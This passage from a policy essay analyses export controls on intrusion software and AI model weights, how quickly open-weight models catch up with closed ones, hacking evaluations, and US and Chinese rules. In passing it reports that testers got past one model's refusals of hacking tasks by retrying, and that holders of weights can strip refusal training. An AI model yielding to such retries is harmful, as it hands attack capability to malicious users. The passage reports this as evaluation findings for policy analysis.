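The owner can even end the control by publishing. *15 C.F.R. Supplement No. 1 to Part 734*, an older set of official answers in the Code of Federal Regulations, states that a scientist needs no licence to send a paper on a controlled subject to a foreign journal, because the regulations do not cover technology that the transaction itself makes public. A company may therefore need a licence to send a secret program to one customer in China but not to publish the same program worldwide.

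Excluding software from control is reasonable once it is public, since no government can recall the copies. It is less obviously reasonable just before publication, when the program is still on one company's computers and is easiest to control. The exclusions let the owner decide whether to publish, partly because requiring a licence to publish would restrict speech and research.

Governments can still make exceptions to the exclusion for published items. The United States controlled published encryption software for years, and since 2020 it has also controlled certain files posted online that a 3D printer or machine tool can use to make the frame or receiver of a gun. In both cases officials worried more about what the file does than about what a reader might learn from it. The exclusion is therefore a policy that governments can change, which matters for open-weight AI models, since later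 US rules exempted them.

### The intrusion software entry

The public-domain exclusion does not cover knowledge shared privately, and this caused trouble for the Wassenaar members in 2013. To restrict the sale of commercial spyware to repressive governments, they added entries based on a new term, "intrusion software". It means software designed to escape detection by security tools or to defeat a device's defences. The software must also either extract or change data, or alter how a program runs so that the program carries out instructions from outside.

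The entries cover the systems and programs for creating, delivering and operating intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. They do not list intrusion software itself. Listing it would have made every infected laptop a controlled item.

Security researchers objected that this described much of their own work. To prove that a flaw is dangerous, a researcher often writes an exploit, which is code that makes the flawed program run instructions supplied from outside. An explanation of how the exploit works could count as technology for developing intrusion software. A researcher in Texas might then need a licence to warn a software maker in Germany, or to discuss the flaw with a foreign colleague in the same office. The public-domain exclusion made this worse, because a researcher could publish the flaw where criminals could read it without a licence, but might need one to report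 it confidentially to the only company able to fix it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2014) put other Wassenaar changes from 2013 into US rules in August 2014 and said a separate rule would follow in September, but its proposal on intrusion software did not appear until May 2015. The proposal would have required a licence for exports to every country except Canada. It drew hundreds of comments, many from companies that feared delays in responding to attacks. The agency did not adopt the proposal, and the United States returned to Wassenaar to renegotiate the text.

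In December 2017, the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to exempt technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response" from the control list. The second term means passing necessary information about an incident to the people responsible for fixing it. A separate note exempts programs that only deliver software updates with the permission of the system's owner. The members also narrowed the entries on equipment and software, which had covered tools for the "operation" of intrusion software or "communication with" it, and now cover tools for its "command and control".

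Foreign supply was a weakness of the entry, since the well-known spyware maker NSO Group is in Israel, which is outside the Arrangement. But the members spent four years working on how to describe harmful knowledge without also describing the knowledge that defenders share. Finished spyware is easier to control than that knowledge because its makers train their customers and keep updating the product, so they know who is using it, much as the supercomputer makers of the 1990s did.

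The United States finally adopted the controls in a rule of October 2021, which took effect in March 2022. The rule included a licence exception that lets companies and researchers send these items to most destinations. The exception is limited for many government buyers in countries of concern, and it does not apply if the exporter knows or has reason to know that someone will use the item on a computer system without the system owner's permission. Exporters therefore have to judge how a customer intends to use a tool, because the same tool can test a network's defences or break into the network.

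## How fast AI capabilities spread through open weights and cheap replication

Control lists normally stop covering a program once its owner publishes it, and several leading AI developers publish model weights every few months. Developers that keep their weights private also lose their lead over time, because competitors train similar models or copy part of the private models' capabilities. A government that wants to list an AI capability therefore needs to know how long only a few developers will have it.

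### How a capability gets out

Publication is the simplest route. A developer uploads a model's weights to a public site, and anyone can copy them. The Chinese company Moonshot AI put the weights of its best model on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in November 2026, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Downloading such a model is much easier than running it. Kimi K3, the predecessor to Moonshot's November release, has 2.8 trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), according to Tunguz (2026). At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on one hard disk. Holding them in memory while the model runs takes about 20 data-centre chips with 141 gigabytes each. People without such chips can pay a cloud company that has downloaded the model to run it for them.

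Publication also ends the developer's control over how people use the model. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, block users and withdraw the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by the British government's AI Security Institute, explains that developers permanently lose these options once the weights are public. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, but users who have the weights can often reverse that training. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some of the institute's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by retrying a few times.

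Users can also improve a published model, just as owners of Silicon Graphics computers could add processors after the sale. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with substantially more training. Anyone else with K3's weights, enough chips and the skill could have tried the same.

Independent replication means that another developer trains its own model to the same level of capability. This takes chips, data, engineers and a lot of money, but no access to the original model. Knowing that the capability is achievable also helps. The second developer may also keep its model private, so replication may not make the capability public. Replication still matters for foreign availability, because under the US test an item counts as available to a country that makes it.

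A follower distils a stronger model by sending it a very large number of questions, often through ordinary paid accounts, and training its own model on the answers. The follower's model must already be fairly capable. A licence requirement for weights would not stop this, because only text crosses the border. But the follower can learn only what the answers contain. If the stronger model refuses to write attack code, for example, the follower will learn little about writing it.

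A thief can get the whole model by copying the weights from the developer's servers, by breaking in or with an employee's help. Listing the weights would make it an offence to send them abroad without a licence, but a thief is unlikely to comply, so preventing theft depends on the developer's security.

Outsiders struggle to tell distillation from replication, since both produce a good model at another company, and a company can do both at once. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling one of the American company Anthropic's Claude models. Even if the accusation is true, we still don't know how much of K3's ability came from Claude and how much from Moonshot's own work.

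### The newest measurements

The availability lag is the time between a capability's first appearance in a closed model and its first appearance in an open-weight one. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured it on 3 December with an index that puts models from different years on one scale. For each major open-weight release, the lag is the number of days since a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same score on 1 September. The lag was 175 days for Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, whose weights came out on 1 December.

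These two models also allow a rough estimate of the lower bound of controllability from the Stanford computer studies, which was the larger of C (Western products that leak) and F (supply from outside the control). Nobody can control weights that are already public, so on Raschka's index C is at least 323, the score of Amazon's Ergo, and F is at least 337, the score of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The best closed model scores 368. For computers in the late 1990s C was the larger figure, but for general AI ability it now seems to be F. The bound would not fall even if American and Chinese companies both stopped publishing weights, because existing copies would remain in use.

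Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models lagged the best closed models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. This was slightly longer than its estimate of three months for January 2023 to October 2025. For each day in the 2026 period, Epoch looked for the most recent date on which the best closed model was not clearly better than that day's best open-weight model. It recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and treated the open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of these runs. When Epoch replaced this generous standard with a requirement that the open model have the higher score, the average lag rose to six months.

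Epoch counts every day when it measures the lag, which gives a longer figure than measuring only on release days, because an open model falls further behind until the next one is released. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for instance, was already 93 days behind by 3 December.

Two government bodies, AISI and CAISI (the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation), run their own tests of the models. CAISI evaluates Chinese releases, and its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compares one of the strongest with earlier American models. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses the index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) is an Epoch analysis of hacking ability. The table shows what these sources found for six of the strongest open-weight releases of 2026.

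| Model | Developer | Weights published | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek, China | April | About 8 months overall (CAISI); 5 months on short hacking tasks and over 7 on long ones (AISI) |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai, China | 16 June | 3.4 months overall (yaroslavvb); about 6 overall and 4 on hacking (CAISI); 4 to 7 on hacking (AISI) |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot, China | Late July | 95 days overall (Raschka) |
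| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai, China | By August | 6 to 7 months on hacking (Barry) |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot, China | 4 November | 64 days overall (Raschka) |
| Ergo | Amazon, US | 1 December | 175 days overall (Raschka) |

The estimates depend heavily on the choice of test, and for GLM-5.2 alone they range from a little over three months to seven. Kimi K3.1 Pro looked even better on another Artificial Analysis index when Moonshot launched it in October. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that it scored 55, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, both at 53.

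### What the hacking tests found

An export control entry would concern a particular dangerous ability, so an average over all kinds of tasks is of limited use. Hacking is the ability with the best public measurements. AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and also had them attack simulated company networks. The attack on one of these networks, "The Last Ones", requires a sequence of 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

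GLM-5.2 did as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the simulated networks, it only matched Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. AISI gives the second result less weight because it has few such networks. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, since it made no special effort to maximize their performance. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the gap in hacking seems to have narrowed.

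In July 2026, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* found that K3 was ahead of GLM-5.2 but still far behind the best American models.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached in "The Last Ones", out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks on that network in 10 attempts | Not stated | 1 | 6 and 7 |
| Browser flaws turned into full control of the target, out of 41 | Not stated | 0 | 20 on average |

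The bottom row covers flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. K3 could do some of the work of exploiting them but never completed the last and most dangerous part. A lag measured in months can hide this kind of difference. K3 has not yet defeated a control meant to keep that last part out of reach, however close it came on general tests.

The comparison may overstate how much the American models would help an attacker, because the testers switched off those models' safeguards to measure their maximum capability. K3's safeguards didn't prevent it from attempting the attacks, so a criminal with an ordinary account might get more help from K3 than from a stronger American model. The simulated network also had no defenders, so K3 might not do as well against a real company.

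Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that at the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored zero on Irregular's long attack scenarios. Closed models first solved some of them in early 2026, and K3 also solved some a few months later.

A model that is months behind can still do damage. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 attacked six versions of Firefox. It identified flaws from security fixes that the developers had published but not yet delivered to users, and built working attacks for about $1,000 per version.

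### Tests that flatter the followers

Most of the overall figures rely on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. If the questions are public, a developer can train its model on similar ones, and the score rises faster than the general ability it is supposed to measure. *How far behind are open models?* found that open models were 4 to 6 months behind on nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on eight private ones.

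These numbers are not directly comparable with Raschka's or Epoch's. When an open model passes several old scores at once, *How far behind are open models?* counts each gap on the new model's release date, so Kimi K2.5 has one gap of about ten months although it was not ten months behind overall. But the public and private figures use the same method, so the definition is unlikely to explain the difference of roughly four months between them. Epoch AI also accepts that open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise public scores. If Epoch's four-month average needs a similar correction, the real lag is closer to eight months.

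Using the same tests for every model can also weaken comparisons across several years. yaroslavvb found that lags since 2023 ranged from 2.2 to 9.8 months, but used the hard tests of 2026 for every model. Models from 2023 score near zero on these tests, so small differences in score decide which one looks better. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, also warn against using one fixed set of benchmarks for different periods.

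They add that nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work in January 2025, while GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming tasks that companies pay Anthropic for. On Raschka's index, the lag shrank only slightly, from 130 days for R1 to 95 for K3, but people could do much more with a free model.

### What replication costs

How long a buyer without access to a closed model must wait for similar capabilities depends on whether somebody publishes the weights of a good model. If nobody did, the buyer would have to train one, and the wait would depend on how fast the price of training falls.

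Suppose a capability costs C0 to train at first and the cost halves every h months. After t months it costs C0 × 2^(−t/h). Setting this equal to a buyer's budget B gives the waiting time:

T = h × log2(C0/B)

If the first cost is $500 million and the budget is $5 million, the cost has to fall by a factor of 100, which takes 6.64 halvings. That takes about 53 months if the cost halves every 8 months, and about 27 months if it halves every 4. The next table gives the waiting time for other budgets.

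| Budget | h = 8 months | h = 6.5 months | h = 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| $250 million | 8 | 6.5 | 4 |
| $50 million | 27 | 22 | 13 |
| $5 million | 53 | 43 | 27 |
| $500,000 | 80 | 65 | 40 |

The middle column is based on figures from Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. They report that the computing power a dollar buys doubled about every two years, and that better algorithms halved the computing needed for image recognition every nine months. Together, these trends halve the cost of image recognition about every 6.5 months.

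In two of their examples, the cost of reaching a given level of performance fell at similar rates. Training a program to recognise images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, so the cost halved roughly every 6.3 months. OpenAI's GPT-3 language model cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price, which implies a halving about every 7.2 months.

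Epoch AI's data allow a slightly newer comparison. GPT-4, from March 2023, took an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train. DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, took 3.3 × 10^24 and scored higher. The computing needed to match GPT-4 therefore halved at least every eight months, and cheaper hardware would bring the halving time for cost down to about six months. These figures suggest an h of six to seven months, though none of them covers models from 2025 or 2026.

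Single pairs of models can also be very misleading. Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) and an updated DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) have almost the same score in Epoch's data, but R1 took about an eighth of the training compute. Taken literally, this means the compute needed for that score halved every month. More likely, Anthropic used more compute than the score required, or DeepSeek gained from tuning to public tests or training on other models' answers. Followers can evidently reduce their training compute by much more than the general fall in compute requirements would allow.

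The formula is also limited because it assumes that h stays constant and that the buyer knows the latest methods, and because C0 often leaves out salaries and failed experiments. It does show, however, that if controls double the price of computing for a buyer, they add only h months to the wait, whatever the budget.

It also explains why publication matters so much more than cheap training. If h is 6.5 months, a group with $5 million would have to wait more than three and a half years to train the $500 million model itself. But if one rich company publishes an equivalent model after four months, the group can download it then. The cost of training falls by only about a third in those four months, so a company that catches up that quickly must be spending heavily or saving money in some other way.

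The cost of running a model has also become low enough for many users. In AISI's tests, on tasks that both models always solved, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips match the best models within a year. After that, users no longer need the data-centre hardware that the largest open models require.

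### Why the leaders stay ahead

Pilz and colleagues separate two effects of falling costs. The access effect means that reaching a given level of performance takes less money, so more developers can afford it. The performance effect means that the same money buys a better model, which helps the richest developers as well as the followers.

Suppose one developer spends $500 million on a model and another spends $5 million. If costs halve, they can train models that used to cost $1 billion and $10 million. Both have improved, but the larger developer still has a hundred times the resources. Leading developers have also increased their spending faster than others and kept some of their methods secret. New capabilities, including dangerous ones, will therefore usually appear first at a few large companies, even while older capabilities spread. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI models, describes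 open models as in "perpetual catch-up".

Whether this lead helps depends on the danger. If two armies use AI to plan operations against each other, the one with the better model keeps an advantage even after the other has matched last year's version. But if a certain level of ability is enough to help someone make a biological weapon, the leader's newer model doesn't take that ability away from others who have it. Pilz and colleagues make a related point about tasks with a ceiling, such as reading handwritten digits. Programs have done this with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so the leaders have almost no room to improve and everyone else can catch up.

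A lead can still give defenders time, because companies can use the strongest closed models to find and repair flaws before attackers have an open model that finds them. AISI therefore calls the lag "a preparation time". Encryption controls served a similar purpose in the 1990s. With AI, however, defenders have only a few months, and Pilz and colleagues expect fields such as biotechnology to favour attackers even when defenders have better models.

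### The lag and the time it takes to list an item

The etching machine assessment took about seven months from the industry's claim to the US government's finding. That procedure removed a control rather than adding one, but it is a fair guide to how long officials need if they collect evidence properly. Wassenaar takes about nine months to decide on a proposal, and the EU then took almost another year to apply the 2025 decisions.

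Claude Opus 4.6 shows how open-weight models can catch up before a control takes effect. Anthropic released it on 5 February 2026. If a government had proposed a control on models with its hacking ability that March, the members could not have agreed to it before December. GLM-5.2, which anyone could download, reached about the same level on CAISI's tests when it came out on 16 June. If the members had agreed in December and the EU took as long as it did last time, the entry would apply there from about November 2027. If open-weight models lag closed ones by four to eight months, they would by then have reached the level of closed models from March to July 2027.

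A single government can act faster if it doesn't gather evidence first, as the United States did with its chipmaking rules of October 2022. Even a quick rule would have to take effect within about two months to precede an open model that trails as closely as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Governments could also write the entry in advance and set its threshold above anything already public. The Stanford researchers similarly forecast which computers would be uncontrollable two years later. A licence requirement would then apply as soon as a closed model crossed the threshold, and might keep its weights from foreign buyers until an open model caught up. But officials would have to predict the dangerous ability and find a way to measure it before any model had it. They would also have to raise the threshold every few months, while Wassenaar changes its lists once a year.

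### What could lengthen the lag

Raschka and Epoch AI both acknowledge that measurements of the lag start when a company releases a closed model, although the company may have had it for some time. If a developer tests a model privately for three months before release and the measured lag is four months, the actual lag is seven months. A developer that keeps its strongest model entirely to itself lengthens the lag further, because nobody outside can distil it.

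Large jumps could also take longer to copy than steady improvements. Two closed models from April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the biggest increases in hacking ability since AISI began testing. AISI said that its figures did not predict whether open models would match these increases, and K3 had not done so in July. By October, GLM-5.3 had reached the level of closed models from six to seven months earlier, about when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared. It may therefore have come close to those two, but this depends on how the two tests compare.

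The measured lag between Chinese and American developers is much shorter than China's shortage of chips would suggest. According to Bogaart and colleagues, about 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. If American developers had seven times as much computing capacity for training as Chinese ones, the formula would predict a lag of about 18 months at an h of 6.5. However, national totals are only a crude guide to what one company can use, and Chinese developers may also be distilling American models, training more efficiently or using chips they are not allowed to have. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the White House accused Moonshot in July of using banned Nvidia chips. Stricter enforcement of the rules on chips and remote computing might therefore lengthen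 the lag, especially if such chips were important to K3.

Action against distillation might do the same. An American company can close accounts that ask suspiciously many questions, although it must first find them among its ordinary customers. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why K3 was so far behind on hacking, which would make sense if the American models had refused to produce the answers Moonshot needed. But on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks and its next model, K3.1 Pro, solved 81%. Within about three months, Moonshot seems to have made up much of whatever K3 had failed to learn from other models.

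Chinese developers may also publish less in future. According to Epoch AI's data, Alibaba already offers some of its best models, including Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus, only through its own service. China's draft export rules could affect what other companies release. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from K3.1 Pro's training data before publishing the weights. The effect was small: a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks in the same test. Anyone who found K3.1 Pro too limited could instead download a competing open model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which solved 85.7% according to Moonshot's figure, cited by Constantin.

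## Two attempts to list model weights, in the United States and China

Under Part 768, the American procedure for foreign availability, a foreign item must be available in fact, come from a non-US source, exist in sufficient quantity and be of comparable quality. An open-weight model from China meets most of these criteria on the day it is released. For example, an American developer that needed a licence to send a closed model's weights to a buyer in China could base its claim on Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

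The developer could prove availability by downloading the weights while an official watched. Moonshot is a Beijing company, so the source is foreign. The quantity is sufficient because anyone can copy the weights. A buyer needs chips to run the model, but it would need them for the American weights too, and chips have their own entries on the control list.

The whole dispute would therefore be about comparable quality, and specifically about performance. Large language models hardly differ in function or technological approach, their weights do not wear out, and a buyer can retrain an open model without asking its maker. The developer could point to general tests, on which Kimi K3.1 Pro was only about two months behind the best closed models when its weights came out. The Defense Department could point to the hacking tests, on which the model's predecessor, K3, had been far behind. Both comparisons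 are sound, and the choice between them depends on what the control is for.

An exporter could not base a foreign availability claim on Amazon's Ergo, an American open-weight model, because Amazon is a US supplier. But anyone in China can download Ergo, so the control on the closed model would be just as useless as if Ergo were Chinese. A sensible rule for weights has to count every published model, whoever made it, as the first American attempt did.

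### Entry 4E091

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* on 15 January 2025. Most of the rule concerned chips, with quotas on the computing power that most countries could import. It also created entry 4E091 for the weights of certain advanced closed-weight models. Sending those weights abroad would have required a licence, with an exception for companies based in the United States and 18 close allies. The control also covered some weights that companies trained abroad on American chips.

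The entry covered closed weights trained with 10^26 FLOP or more. It left out published weights, and it left out any closed model trained with less compute than the most advanced published one. If C is the closed model's training compute and C_open is that of the most advanced published model, a model was controlled only if it was closed and

C ≥ max(10^26, C_open)

In January 2025 the fixed number was the minimum for control, because the largest well-documented open model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, had taken less compute to train, about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The table shows how the rule would have applied to two hypothetical closed models as other developers published larger open models.

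| Most advanced published model | Floor | Closed model A (1.5 × 10^26) | Closed model B (4 × 10^26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| 2 × 10^26 FLOP | 2 × 10^26 | No licence | Licence needed |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 | No licence | No licence |

Under 4E091, model A would have lost its licence requirement as soon as somebody published the weights of a larger model. Nobody would have had to file a claim and wait for a finding, as SEMI had to do for etching machines. The Stanford researchers had wanted officials to recalculate the lower bound of controllability every year, and this formula would have updated a version of it with every major open release. It also copied the rule in Part 768 that frees items no better than the one assessed, using compute to measure which was better.

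Models built on open ones needed a special test, based on how much training the second developer had added. Suppose the most advanced open model took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train, and a hospital group privately trains it further on medical records, using another 10^23. The total includes the original developer's training, so it is above the floor. Under the plain formula, the hospital group would need a licence for its model, even though all but 0.05% of the training went into a model anyone can download for free.

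A large addition can give a model capabilities that the original open weights lack. The extra training that turned K3 into Kimi K3.1 Pro made it much better at exploiting software flaws. If Moonshot had kept the new weights private, nobody could have got that improvement by downloading K3. Small additions can also be dangerous if they remove a model's refusals, but anyone who has the open weights can make the same change, so a licence requirement would not prevent it.

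### Reasons and objections

The BIS web page *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* gives the agency's general aims. BIS wanted to reduce the risks from "unchecked proliferation of the most advanced AI models" and from the largest computing clusters, and to give industry a three-year plan it could rely on. It exempted published weights because it judged that the benefits of open publication outweighed the risks for the time being. The moving floor follows from that exemption, since requiring a licence for a model weaker than the published ones would not stop buyers from getting a better one.

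The loudest objections were about chips. Nvidia, which designs most AI chips, and the cloud company Oracle publicly criticised the rule, mainly because it limited sales to countries outside the favoured group. Two other objections apply to the weights entry itself.

Developers of closed models seldom export the weights, because they sell access instead. The entry would have mattered mainly when an American company wanted to install its model in a foreign data centre to serve customers there, or when a foreign firm trained a very large model on American chips. Such cases will probably become more common, but they are a small part of how capabilities spread.

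The other is that exporters may not know C_open, because developers do not have to disclose their training compute and outsiders have to estimate it. A common rule of thumb multiplies six by the number of parameters the model uses for each token (a word or piece of a word) and by the number of tokens in its training. For Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, this gives the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP above. If a Chinese developer publishes a model but not its token count, nobody outside the company can calculate this accurately. An American exporter whose model was close to the floor would have had to guess at a competitor's figures, and could have committed an offence by guessing wrong. Relying on such guesses fits badly with the Wassenaar criterion that an entry be clear and objective.

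### The decision not to enforce it

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and would rescind it. It argued that the rule would have held back American innovation and damaged relations with the dozens of countries in its second tier. Neither reason has much to do with model weights. The moving floor was therefore never tested, and the decision to rescind the rule is very little evidence of whether the floor would have worked.

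In July 2026 the Federal Register record of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) still described the rule as an interim final rule, in effect since 13 January 2025. The government's spring 2025 regulatory agenda lists the same rule under the title "Rescinding", and the file for its 67 public comments is now headed "Redesigned Framework". Based on these records, BIS had stopped enforcing the entry without finishing the repeal. The US government later tried a direct order on Anthropic's main models, in June 2026, but had withdrawn it by 6 July, when the Shenzhen trade bulletin *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026) came out.

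### China's draft of October 2026

Chinese companies publish the strongest open models. Shen (2026), in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, reported in July that policy analysts expected new rules because models such as GLM-5.2 were catching up with the leaders. Later that month, according to Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026), the Financial Times reported that the commerce ministry was consulting Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (the company behind Z.ai) about limits on overseas transfers. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, warned against reading too much into President Xi Jinping's praise for open source that July. Xi had also called for security and controllability in the same speech, and Webster thought Beijing had not yet decided how to balance these with openness.

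On 16 October, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed, in Announcement No. 48, adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. Of these, 23 concern AI and the rest concern biomedicine and solar power.

The catalogue rests on foreign trade law and is not a dual-use list in the Wassenaar sense. When the ministries last changed it, in *关于调整发布《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》的公告* (2025), they noted that dual-use technology falls under the separate export control system. Officials therefore do not have to show that an item has military value or that foreigners cannot get it elsewhere.

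Rong (2026), in the magazine article *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, sets out the tests for large models. The core technology of a model, including its weights, is restricted if the model meets any one of three conditions:

- it took at least 10^26 FLOP to train;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- its capability is in the global top ten at the time of export.

*DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) reports that, under the draft, companies could not export a model trained on what Chinese law calls "core data", and would need a licence to export one trained on "important data", whatever its size. The draft lists AI agents separately, with thresholds such as planning a chain of 20 or more subtasks or coordinating at least 60 agents at once.

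The ministry explained its exemptions in a Q&A published by CCTV News, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). Technology that is already public, through open-source release or academic papers, would not be controlled. Publishing a restricted model for the first time would count as an export, but the developer would get an automatic licence, which the ministry describes as close to declaring the export and going ahead. Selling access through an app, a website or a programming interface would not need a licence. Installing a restricted model on servers abroad would need a licence, which would be automatic if the Chinese company owns the cloud.

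Rong applies the tests to four Chinese models.

| Model | Which test it meets | Weights public? | Effect of the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Over 2 trillion parameters | Yes | Exempt |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Over 2 trillion parameters | Yes, in its open version | Open version exempt |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Top ten (it has 1.6 trillion parameters) | Yes | Exempt |
| ERNIE 5.0 | Over 2 trillion parameters | No | Restricted |

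Only ERNIE 5.0, from the search company Baidu, would remain under control. A foreign firm that wanted to run it on its own servers would need Baidu to get a licence, although the firm could download Kimi K3 immediately. The draft exempts published models but does not extend the exemption to unpublished models that are no better. The moving floor in the American entry was designed to make that comparison.

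The two governments also treat publication differently. The American rules exclude published software, so a developer can publish without asking anyone, whereas a Chinese developer would first need a licence from the ministry. The licence may be automatic, but the ministry would learn which restricted model was about to become public while the weights were still on one company's computers, and could presumably stop granting the licence automatically if it objected. The American exclusion provides no such check before publication. How much this difference matters will depend on whether the ministry ever delays a release.

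### What the draft is for

The ministry says it is worried about misuse, and mentions technology that generates malicious code, which attackers could use against infrastructure, defence and government systems. Analysts interviewed by Global Times for *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) gave a more commercial reason. They said China used to import most of its technology but now exports it as well, so it needs to keep core technologies from leaving the country.

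Rong connects the draft to Manus, an AI agent that Chinese developers launched in the spring of 2025. The company behind it moved to Singapore that summer and agreed in December to sell itself to Meta for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Chinese regulators prohibited the sale in April 2026, and in August Manus announced that it was independent again. An export catalogue that covers changes of ownership would give officials a rule to apply in advance to similar sales.

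Foreign availability is not relevant in a case like that. Meta could already build agents and use open Chinese models, but it wanted a particular company, with its engineers and unpublished know-how, and the Chinese government wanted to keep them. A top-ten rank is a reasonable way to identify companies a government does not want to lose, but that does not make it a good way to decide which weights a foreign buyer cannot get elsewhere.

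### Registration, and the wait for a final list

The announcement included a registration requirement that took effect at once. Until the final catalogue comes into force, anyone exporting a technology on the draft list must first register it with the ministry. Exporters decide for themselves whether their technology is covered. According to the CCTV News text, the requirement applies when a company transfers ownership abroad, licenses Chinese technology for use abroad or comes under foreign control, and it includes exports already under way. The ministry wants to find out how much demand there is for such exports. American officials had a similar aim for their encryption controls in the 1990s.

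In China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026), Leonhard Xu of the consultancy Sinolytics said that the immediate duty to register covers ongoing exports, but that in most cases control does not mean a ban. The trade lawyer Ting Peng said in the same report that registration could also affect investments, licensing deals and company sales.

The first results came within a week, on 22 October, when an account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and obtained "open-source and overseas licensing rights". Foreigners had been using DeepSeek's models for almost two years by then. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) explains that the registration concerned transfers of the technology itself, since the draft does not cover online services. Still, nobody before October had described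 publishing weights as a right that a Chinese company had to obtain.

The new duty does not seem to have stopped open releases so far. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro only 19 days after the announcement, and a stricter ministry would have had good reason to restrict a model that strong first.

The public could comment until 15 November. China had not issued a final list by early December, and two earlier revisions suggest that finalizing it may take some time.

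| Draft | Final list | Time taken | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 December 2022 | 21 December 2023 | About 12 months | 7 proposed additions became 4 |
| 2 January 2025 | 15 July 2025 | About 6 months | Still 1 addition, 1 revision and 3 removals |

The Ministry of Commerce's *关于《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》修订公开征求意见的通知* (2022) gives the figures for the first draft. *因时而变* (Duan, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes the outcome and adds that the ministries narrowed several of the new advanced-technology entries after hearing from industry. For the second revision, Xinhua's *China solicits public opinion on adjustment of tech export ban catalog* (2025) reports the draft, and its *China revises catalog of technologies subject to export controls* (2025) reports the result. At the same pace as these two revisions, the AI entries would become final between about May and October 2027. Two cases are little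 evidence for a forecast, and neither involved anything as contested as AI models. In the meantime, the registration rule applies, and the ministry can collect data on the exports it plans to license.

A fixed number may be out of date by then. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, as the comparison of GPT-4 with DeepSeek-V3 suggested, a developer could match a 10^26 FLOP model of October 2026 a year later with about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, well below the compute limit. The top-ten test does not have this problem, because it compares models with each other rather than with a fixed number. The ministry has also promised to remove technologies that are no longer advanced, but an official has to decide when a technology has reached that point.

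### Whether compute, size or rank can stand in for quality

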